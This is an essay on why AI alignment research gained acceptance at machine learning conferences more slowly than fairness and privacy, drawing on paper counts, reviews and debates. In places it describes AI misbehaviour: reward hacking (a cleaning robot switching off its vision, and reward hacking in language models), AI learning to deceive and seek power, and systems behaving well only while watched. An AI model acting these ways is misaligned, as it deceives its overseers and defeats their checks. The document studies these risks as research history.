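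Differential privacy and fairness overlap too much to count as separate cases. Dwork helped to create both, and Moritz Hardt and Aaron Roth worked on privacy before they worked on fairness. The fairness papers that NIPS reviewers read in 2016 were often by researchers who had already persuaded computer scientists that theorems could address a social concern, or by their students and colleagues. Part of fairness's success may have come from the earlier success of differential privacy.

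### Alignment's mathematics without its reputation

Safe reinforcement learning comes closest to a controlled comparison for alignment. In its standard form, an agent looks for the behaviour $\pi$ that earns the most reward while keeping some expected cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

A warehouse robot might earn a point for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost of 1 for each collision, with a limit of one collision in a hundred shifts. The designer specifies both the reward and the cost. Alignment researchers work with the same agents, states and rewards, but ask what happens when the designer gets the reward and cost wrong.

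Safe reinforcement learning came from control engineering and robotics and had no connection with the singularity or MIRI. If reputation held alignment back, safe reinforcement learning should have done much better, but it doesn't seem to have. Between 2016 and 2018, NIPS had eight clear alignment papers and 14 borderline ones, seven of which have "safe" in the title.

This evidence is weak, because submission numbers are unknown here too, and people who worked on safe robots could also publish at robotics conferences. But it suggests that the modest number of alignment papers had more to do with what the two subjects shared, such as a lack of common tests, than with the people associated with alignment. OpenAI did not release Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with a separate score for hazards, until late 2019.

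*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, finds that the number of papers has risen each year since 2016, with a significant portion on safe reinforcement learning. The review counts this work as AI safety, though the researchers who did it may not have called it that in 2016.

### Fairness papers without a method

Nearly all the NIPS fairness papers with public reviews offered a formal definition, an algorithm or a measurement. Much other fairness research offered none of these. For example, at the first FAT* conference in 2018, Reuben Binns presented a paper whose argument would be hard to test with an experiment. It discussed what political philosophy could teach people who write fairness definitions, such as why discrimination is wrong.

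The two conferences' calls for papers that year show where such work belonged. FAT* asked for submissions from the humanities and law as well as computer science, and welcomed position and policy papers. It had a separate topic for law, policy and social science, with its own chairs, so that people who knew the area would review the papers. NeurIPS said that its typical papers mixed algorithmic, theoretical and experimental results. (It also warned authors against "decorative math" added to make a paper look more substantial, so a formula alone was not supposed to help.)

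Later figures support the same conclusion. Silva found 254 papers substantially about race that were accepted between 2020 and 2025. The three ethics conferences in the study published 139 of them, about 8 percent of all the papers they accepted. The four general machine learning and AI conferences, which included NeurIPS and ICML, published 30, about 0.06 percent. Papers that named Black communities used evidence from participants, deployed systems and audits several times as often as ethics research generally. Silva used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but misclassification could hardly produce a gap this large.

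The main conferences therefore seem to have welcomed formal fairness work rather than fairness work in general. Present harm and existing law were, if anything, more prominent in legal and interpretive papers, yet few of these appeared in the main track. This was partly because their authors chose not to submit, since a lawyer had little reason to send a paper to NIPS once FAT* existed. Nobody knows how many such papers NIPS rejected.

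Alignment papers should therefore be compared with fairness papers of the same kind. Reward learning papers resembled formal fairness papers, and NIPS published some of both. An essay on why advanced machines might pursue bad goals was more like Binns's paper than the paper on equal opportunity. Such essays had no equivalent of FAT* until the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which also began in 2018 but was small and covered both fairness and alignment.

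### How learning from preferences became ordinary

The most informative comparison is with alignment after 2018, because the subject stayed roughly the same while its reception changed. The change came from a method that OpenAI and DeepMind published at NIPS in 2017, which one reviewer had called a trivial extension of earlier work.

Its core carried over to language models almost untouched. A person reads two answers, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts the choice from the difference:

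$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If $A$ scores 2 points more than $B$, the reward model predicts that people will choose it 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit thousands of real choices. The language model $\pi$ then learns to write answers that score well:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

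Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from $\pi_0$, its starting version. Without this penalty, the model tends to find odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human comparisons to train models to summarize text in 2020 and to follow general instructions in early 2022. In the 2022 work, people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, came out that November. In 2023, researchers at Stanford showed how to train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. By then Anthropic had published a large collection of human comparisons, and capable open models were available to try the method on.

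A student could now start an alignment project from shared data and existing methods, as fairness students could in 2017. But the comparisons record which answer a rater chose, which may not be what the rater would want on reflection or what anyone else wants. Researchers still lacked the true objective but had agreed on a stand-in for it, as fairness researchers had when they accepted recorded repayments and arrests.

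### From 34 papers to 1,282

A topic's share of papers is more informative than its paper count, because the conferences grew so much. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

Silva counted 34 AI safety papers among those the ten conferences accepted in 2020, or 0.5 percent. The count rose to 160 (1.5 percent) in 2023, 580 (4.0 percent) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. Ethics, which here includes fairness and privacy, stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent throughout, so safety overtook it in 2025. Silva made the count to criticise this shift, arguing that safety research ignores harm to Black people. Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly, focusing on highly capable systems and leaving out general work on robustness and explanation. The definition is still broader than alignment,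 because it includes work on interpreting what happens inside such systems. About a quarter of the 2,182 safety papers are on training models to follow human preferences, overseeing models that are hard to check, or agent foundations.

As safety research grew, nearly 94 percent of its papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72 percent of the safety papers. In six years there were 37 papers on agent foundations, 14 on models that scheme or deceive, and two on controlling an untrusted model. This pattern arises partly because each paper counts only under its main topic and several of these topics were new. Still, as in 2016, the conferences published a great deal of safety research that could be scored automatically and very little about idealised agents.

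### New names for the category

The conferences' subject lists changed more slowly. In 2024 ICLR had an area called "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy", and *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) counts 535 papers in it. For the 2026 conference, *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025), a post on a peer-review forum, lists 1,512 submissions under "Alignment, Fairness, Safety", making it the fourth-largest area.

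The area's name now listed alignment first, and its number of papers had almost tripled. Submissions to the conference had also almost tripled, so the area's share rose only from about 7.3 to 7.7 percent. These totals also don't separate alignment papers from the rest of the area.

ICML's 2026 call for papers still does not list alignment as a topic. It puts safety under "trustworthy machine learning", beside fairness, privacy and robustness. The accepted papers suggest that alignment no longer needs its own entry. In the list that Hugging Face publishes, a paper on training language models to satisfy conflicting preferences has "AI Safety" among its keywords but is filed under large language models, while the safety area includes a paper on detecting computer-generated images. Reviewers can now treat alignment research as ordinary work on language models, much as they treated reward learning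 as ordinary reinforcement learning in 2016.

### Did reviewers become kinder?

The rise in numbers does not show that alignment papers became easier to get accepted, because no conference publishes an acceptance rate for alignment alone. Overall, conferences became a little harder to get into. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 3,704 acceptances from 11,603 submissions in 2025, or 32 percent, and 5,357 from 19,525 in 2026, or 27 percent.

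The nearest figures, for ICLR's combined area of societal considerations in 2024, are ambiguous, but neither of two analyses found that reviewers favoured it. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) gives the area an acceptance rate of 30 percent, about the same as optimization (31 percent) and robotics (32 percent) but far below learning theory (50 percent). In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) place it among the three areas that did worst that year, though they warn that its vague definition may be partly responsible.

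Xu and colleagues also tested whether papers on different topics are accepted at different rates when reviewers give them the same scores, which nobody could test for NIPS in 2016. They examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that the rates did differ. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the five most successful topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6 percent and the five least successful had 6.6 percent. The typical gap between two topics at that score was much smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026. Equal scores don't prove equal quality, since one group of reviewers may be stricter than another, and area chairs may know things that the scores leave out.

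Their results point to a factor missing from the table, which is whether a topic is new and growing fast. Ten topics that barely existed at ICLR in 2023, such as the use of language models as judges, had an average acceptance rate of 32.5 percent in 2026. Ten older topics that had stopped growing, such as convolutional networks, averaged 24.6 percent, with nearly the same median scores. If NIPS worked similarly in 2016 to 2018, growth may have raised the acceptance rates of fairness and adversarial examples by a few percentage points. Alignment was also new, but it was not yet growing fast enough there to look like the next major topic. This is speculative, because the study covers only ICLR and researchers tend to move into topics that are already doing well.

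### One position paper at two conferences

Reviewers would have had less patience with *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024) than with any of the eight NIPS papers. In it, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that if developers train human-level AI systems the way they train today's best models, the systems could learn to deceive people for higher reward, acquire goals that persist outside training, and seek power to achieve those goals. Ngo and his coauthors call it a position paper and are open about the systems being hypothetical.

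*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* began in 2022 as a report for people who already knew machine learning. According to the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, the report translates earlier arguments about misalignment into the context of deep learning. ICML reportedly rejected the paper in 2023. No reviews from that round are public, so it is impossible to say whether reviewers disliked the subject, wanted experiments or had some other complaint. ICLR accepted the paper as a poster in the main programme of its 2024 conference.

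The paper's acceptance doesn't establish that reviewers had changed their minds about advanced AI, though they may have. ChatGPT appeared between the first version and the acceptance, and the paper could cite emerging evidence from real models. But the paper had also been revised, and it went to a different conference with different reviewers. A paper can be rejected twice and accepted the third time without any change in its field, as happened with the fairness paper by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley.

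In 2024, ICML introduced a track for position papers, which it still handles separately from the main track, so an author with an argument and no experiment no longer has to persuade reviewers that the paper is really about reinforcement learning. "Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents" (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) was presented in the position paper track.

### What changed before the numbers rose?

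Silva's figures rose most sharply between the 2023 and 2024 conferences. Researchers had submitted most of the 2023 papers before ChatGPT's release or within about six months after it, so 2024 was the first year when the whole field had had time to respond.

Shared methods and data came first, between 2020 and 2023. Lab backing had also grown by then, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all needed preference training to sell their products. This was a stronger commercial reason than any company had in 2016, and it resembles Microsoft's reason for studying fair advertising. Present harm became easier to show at about the same time, because anyone with a web browser could make a chatbot give dangerous advice or invent a fact.

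Worry about AI risk also gained academic standing. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, it was much harder to dismiss the worry as ignorance of machine learning. The law can't have contributed much to the rise, because the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, after that year's conference deadlines, although authors may have anticipated it.

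Alignment became a major subject even though nobody had produced an agreed formal definition of what people want, the kind of definition that fairness and privacy had. Alignment researchers also remained separate from the people who study ethics and fairness. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. Alignment researchers evidently did not need to join the fairness community to reach the main conferences, though they may have needed closer ties with machine learning in general, which that figure does not measure.

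### Why eight cases can't settle it

The comparisons are more useful for ruling out explanations than for identifying a cause. Research did not need to address present harm or law to be accepted, because work on adversarial examples succeeded with little connection to either. A formal problem statement was not enough, because agent foundations research had formal statements and did not do well. Shared data fits the pattern better than most factors, though differential privacy is a partial exception.

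But academic standing fits the comparison cases almost as well. Every subject with many papers also had respected researchers and support from large companies. Safe reinforcement learning had respected researchers but few common tests, and it produced a modest number of papers, which slightly favours data as the explanation. This is weak evidence, because it is only one subject and the number of submissions is unknown.

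Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six factors, which can combine in 64 ways if each is either present or absent, and some of the cases involve the same people. The factors also affect one another. Companies fund subjects that respected researchers take up, and researchers build datasets for subjects that companies fund, so a factor can be a result of success as well as a cause. Hindsight may also have biased the choice of cases and the ratings in the table, since it is easy to rate a subject's standing as "high" when one already knows the subject did well. Finally, none of the eight subjects had excellent benchmarks made by people the field did not respect, and such a case would be needed to separate the effect of shared data from that of standing.

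## What did safety researchers learn from the comparison?

Safety researchers rarely compared their field with fairness in print. The two clearest comparisons are a 2020 post by Andrew Critch, who scored both fields as ways to prevent a catastrophe, and a 2024 study of whether each field's benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. Neither addresses why conference reviewers might have treated the two subjects differently. Safety researchers wrote more about how to make their work acceptable to academics, mostly without mentioning fairness.

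### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made the best-known attempt to put safety in terms that machine learning researchers would accept. They described five research problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
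- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, without asking somebody about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

In the first two cases, the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third, the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't practically check it often. In the last two, the objective is right but something goes wrong because of how or where the robot learned. Amodei and colleagues called all five "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design.

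Public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly specified goals. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. For that reason, it focused on five practical research problems, which it expected to become more important as AI systems took on more important work.

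For each problem they suggested methods and experiments. To discourage side effects, for example, a designer could deduct points according to how far the room's present state $s_t$ is from its starting state $s_0$. But a robot with that penalty would also try to stop everybody else from changing the room. It would be better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still:

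$$\text{penalty} = d(s_t,\; s_t^{\text{still}})$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two states. This version also has a fault, because standing still can do harm, for instance when the robot is halfway through lifting a heavy box. Another idea was to penalise the robot for influence over its surroundings. The standard measure of influence is based on how precisely an agent can control things, so a button that cuts off power to a million homes scores only one bit. A graduate student could work on any of these faults without having an opinion about superintelligence.

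"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists fairness as one of six related topics, along with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Amodei and colleagues supported work on fairness and expected useful overlap between these topics and their own, but did not discuss how fairness researchers had won acceptance. One experiment they proposed closely resembles fairness research. The goal is to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it still gives reliable confidence estimates on noisy or accented speech. This matters for fairness because a recogniser that is confidently wrong about accents treats some groups of people worse than others.

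### A paper meant to build agreement

Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and called most earlier discussion of the risks "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei explained the thinking behind the paper more fully that summer in an interview with Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*. He had found scattered technical work on separate kinds of failure, and the long-range warnings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which he considered thought-provoking. He wanted an approach between the two that, for now, dealt only with the kinds of system people had already built.

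Amodei had been drawn to the subject partly by a fairness failure, in which Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. He blamed both the classifier and its training data, and pointed out that the program could not detect that the mistake was offensive. So at least one founder of this style of safety research saw discrimination and accidents as parts of the same problem. Conn had noticed a similar overlap at four White House meetings on AI that summer, where researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues and then talked about control, transparency and bias.

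*Concrete Problems* left out extreme scenarios, but Amodei did not think them impossible. A year later he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AI couldn't destroy humanity, although he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this likely. *Concrete Problems* focused on what could go wrong with a system rather than on how powerful it was, so people who disagreed about the future could work on the same questions. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems, and that people can do it in the same way as other machine learning research.

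Amodei and Olah later helped start the AI company Anthropic, whose founders spoke more frankly about the paper's purpose in a recorded conversation. One founder called it "almost a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously then, so the plan was to collect problems that people already found reasonable and recruit credible authors from several institutions. The same founder talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He said the list had not held up well, because these were not really the right problems, but that the paper had mattered as a way to build consensus.

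Another founder remembered AI researchers as "psychologically damaged" by the AI winter, when interest and funding collapsed after big promises. Worrying about powerful AI required believing that somebody might build it, which many researchers considered immodest. Fairness research didn't require that belief, because a lender's model only had to be good enough for the lender to use. This might plausibly explain why reviewers resisted alignment, but it is the recollection of people who bet on powerful AI and turned out to be right.

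It is hard to tell how much difference *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made. Karnofsky (2016), in a post of the same name, recommended it as a guide to how tractable the risks were, but four of its authors were friends and advisers of his organisation, Open Philanthropy. NIPS published more papers that were clearly about alignment in 2017 than in 2016. These included the one on learning from human preferences, which Amodei and Christiano, both *Concrete Problems* authors, helped to write, but they might well have written it without the earlier paper.

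### An audience that did not want to hear about extinction

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, returned to the subject five years later with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. Their paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021), divided it into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (steering the system) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in how people deploy it). It defined safety research as work aimed at making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this scope is broader than that of *Concrete Problems* because it includes monitoring and effects on wider systems.

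The phrase "long-term and long-tail risks" covers extinction, but a reader could easily miss that. Hendrycks later co-wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts for readers already worried about existential risk, and admitted there that this was intentional. The fifth post explains that *Unsolved Problems* was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". It then explains how work in many of the same research areas could help prevent a catastrophe.

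That was the authors' judgement of their audience, and the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers suggests it was somewhat too pessimistic. But most respondents preferred other work for the time being, so a paper that opened with extinction could still have irritated many of its reviewers.

In the series, Hendrycks and his co-author also advise researchers to choose problems that they can study with experiments and where progress need not make AI more capable in general. For each area, they ask how much improving general ability would help with the problem, and how much solving the problem would add to general ability. If the answer to both is "little", researchers can measure progress on that subproblem separately from general ability.

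They prefer research on honest AI to research on truthful AI. An honest model says only what it believes, while a truthful one must also be right, which any smarter model will be more often. They also recommend work on models that avoid gaining more power than they need. Such work would tend to make a model slightly less capable, so nobody could mistake it for ordinary progress. The post concedes, however, that it is hard to see why an army would want such a model.

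DeepMind had followed a similar strategy with its gridworlds. The advice fits what fairness researchers had done with their definitions and datasets, but the post does not present it as a lesson from them. In fact, one objection listed in the post is that some people think "alignment" should not be associated with ethics at all, because that would intimidate technical researchers.

### What a paper for reviewers leaves out

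This strategy may lead researchers to work on whatever reviewers can most easily judge. The post says that alignment includes further problems that its list omits, many of which nobody has yet made concrete. These may include the hardest parts of alignment. Researchers can test in simulation whether a penalty stops a robot from breaking a vase, but nobody can run an equivalent test on a machine that understands its designers well enough to behave only while they are watching.

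*Concrete Problems* gives the worry some support, since one of the people who wrote it later decided that its problems were mostly the wrong ones. Yet two of the five are still relevant. Reward hacking is now common in language models, and people still cannot check everything those models produce. MIRI took the opposite approach and kept most of its results private. Publishing an imperfect list that thousands of people can improve seems better, provided that its authors are also willing to say later where it was wrong.

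Leaving the main motive out of a paper also raises a question of candour. A reviewer who accepts a paper on robustness has not endorsed an argument about extinction, and could reasonably feel misled on learning that fear of extinction was the authors' main reason for the work. But technical papers often leave out their authors' motives, and this one does not make the experiments any less sound. The omission matters more if readers need the motive to judge whether the authors chose the right problem.

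### How Critch scored the two fields

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, compared fairness and alignment directly. The post, on the AI Alignment Forum, scores ten research areas for readers who want to reduce the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective". They measure separate things:

- **Helpfulness** is how far new work in the area would reduce that risk, allowing for all the people who would use the results for other purposes.
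- **Educational value** is how much somebody worried about the risk would learn from the area.
- **Neglect** is how far technical progress in the area falls short of what Critch thinks necessary. An area that everybody talks about can still be neglected in this sense.

These are seven of the ten areas, each scored out of ten by Critch:

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
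|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Fairness scores far above preference learning, the main kind of alignment research that NIPS had published. The reason is its effect on what Critch calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures for AI to have or avoid certain effects. Examples include "AI should be fair" and "AI should not lead to human extinction." A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away than if researchers have already published them. Fairness researchers had shown that a company could meet at least one such demand, which made AI easier to govern.

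Critch also hoped that fairness research would lead researchers to look for values a whole society could accept, and to notice the society around their inventions. Critch thought people who care about fairness might oppose a rushed release that put enormous power in a few hands, because it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everybody a say. But Critch says most fairness research was not done with existential risk in mind.

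Critch gave preference learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mainly to make products people want and advertisements they click on. He expected them to pay for it anyway, and thought it would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time for treaties about them. He thought the same of alignment research generally. The commercial part of this forecast has held up very well, as ChatGPT showed two years later.

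By Critch's neglect scores, only part of alignment was neglected while fairness grew. Critch rated preference learning as less neglected than fairness in both 2015 and 2020, partly because advertisers had always needed it. The neglected part was agent foundations, whose score hardly changed.

The score attached to a paper also depends a good deal on which area Critch puts it in. Critch lists both the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and its 2018 sequel on Atari games under preference learning, which scores 1 out of 10. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has much the same aim but appears under human-robot interaction, which scores 6, the same as fairness. Critch valued that area because it forces researchers to think about real people. The scores apply to whole areas, so they are a poor guide to the worth of any one paper.

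### What the replies said

Paul Christiano disputed the claim that alignment research mostly speeds up AI development. AI systems might become much more competent than people and try to do things that nobody wants. Christiano saw a direct benefit in research that makes this less likely by giving developers better control over what their systems try to do.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product, in an exchange about research on making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose reliability and speed are each scored out of 100. In Critch's view, a company releases its system once reliability reaches 90. Better research gets it there a year earlier, but the system the public receives is no more reliable. In Christiano's view, the company waits until the two scores add up to 150. Without the research, it might release a system that scores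 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. With the research, it might release one that scores 90 and 60, which would be safer for the public. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that the other factors can be ignored. Neither offered data, and companies probably differ.

Rohin Shah (not the Shah who analysed the NIPS reviews) argued that the two fields need each other. People usually state demands such as fairness in ordinary language, which can't be put directly into a program. Researchers would have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way, and make sure that it still does so in new situations. Preference learning is meant for training systems on examples and comparisons. Another commenter similarly argued that people's views about fairness are unlikely to fit a simple formula and that a system may have to learn them.

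If Shah is right, it makes little sense to give fairness a 6 and preference learning a 1, because preference learning is a tool for achieving fairness. Critch could reply that companies will build the tool anyway. Shah thought the main disagreement was about which risks are greatest. Critch trusted commercial incentives to take care of alignment and worried about governance, while Shah was less confident about alignment and more optimistic about governance.

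Other replies questioned how useful governance demands are. Daniel Filan objected that many of them are unjust or ineffective, for example when established companies shape a regulation to keep out competitors. Critch replied that fairness was worth having in itself, because "when things are more fair, people fight less". Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that governments needed new research first. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the records are not good enough. He thought they could do the same with powerful AI, whatever the state of fairness research.

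Holtman's example is strong, but it works best for rules about how a company develops a product. A regulator who wants to check whether a model discriminates still needs a definition and a test, and those came from fairness research.

Vanessa Kosoy distinguished two bad futures, one in which AI serves nobody and one in which it faithfully serves a small group that takes all the power. Alignment in the usual sense addresses the first, while Critch's favoured areas are more relevant to the second. Which to work on depends on how hard each problem is and whether somebody will solve it anyway. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that the second should come first.

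### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Critch suspected that alignment research was close to ordinary product development. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested a related suspicion, that people can present ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, which partly continues his argument about side effects on capability.

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability, based on twelve tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. The score is the weighted sum of test results that best separates the models, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between them. The researchers then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the ability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are identical,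 and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 62.1% |
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
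| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the text does not give the answer | −37.3% |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Bias when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
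| Winogender | Gender bias | 75.6% |

On this evidence, a company could improve its scores for alignment or scalable oversight by training a bigger model, but it could not do so on three of the five bias benchmarks. The other two, Winogender and the unambiguous half of BBQ, largely test ability, and Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind had reported the BBQ half as a measure of safety. So gains in ability can be relabelled as gains in fairness too, but fairness researchers had more tests of something that general progress in ability did not already improve.

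The result also bears on alignment's later acceptance as ordinary research on language models. A reviewer in 2024 who treated a paper on preference training as another way to build a better chatbot was largely right about what its benchmarks measured, because people prefer cleverer answers and training a model to please them rewards cleverness.

The correlations don't show that alignment research is useless, because they compare different models, whereas a researcher usually wants to know whether a technique improves one model. Ren and colleagues recognise this difference for the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its results. Across models it mostly tracks accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5 percent, but it can still be a fair way to compare techniques on a single model. The same could be true of an alignment benchmark. A low correlation also doesn't prove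 that a bias benchmark is any good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too. The models in the study, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now well out of date.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with general ability. This would take authors little effort and give reviewers a quick way to check whether a paper is about safety at all. The researchers add that intuition is a poor guide to this correlation. For example, two benchmarks on machine ethics gave opposite results. More capable models did much better at recognising moral considerations, with a correlation of 82.2 percent, but somewhat worse in text adventures that tested whether they behaved ethically.

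### Attempts to join the fields

Critch proposed bringing the fields together by having people worried about extinction move into fairness, accountability and similar areas, and point them towards larger risks. Shah's argument suggests a joint project instead. Fairness researchers could say which decisions of a lending model are acceptable, and alignment researchers could train the model to make such decisions and check that it still does when the applicants change. Cooper had found in fairness research that the people who supply the judgements may disagree or judge badly, and the joint project would have the same problem.

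Another approach is to test alignment's categories against real events. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues defined with real cases, to find what the original definitions miss. Fairness researchers had long had such cases, including COMPAS. Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary cleaning robot, and only its designer's intentions counted. In a real office, the cleaners, the tenants and the owner of the vase might all want different things.

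Safety and ethics researchers have mostly stayed apart. In the 2025 study of twelve conferences, over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with the roughly half expected if the groups were equally large and researchers chose their co-authors at random. Some separation is normal between any two specialities, because people write papers with colleagues from their own laboratory. But four years after *Concrete Problems*, Critch still had to explain to readers of an alignment forum why fairness might matter to them, and apologised in advance to anyone offended by the low score for preference learning.
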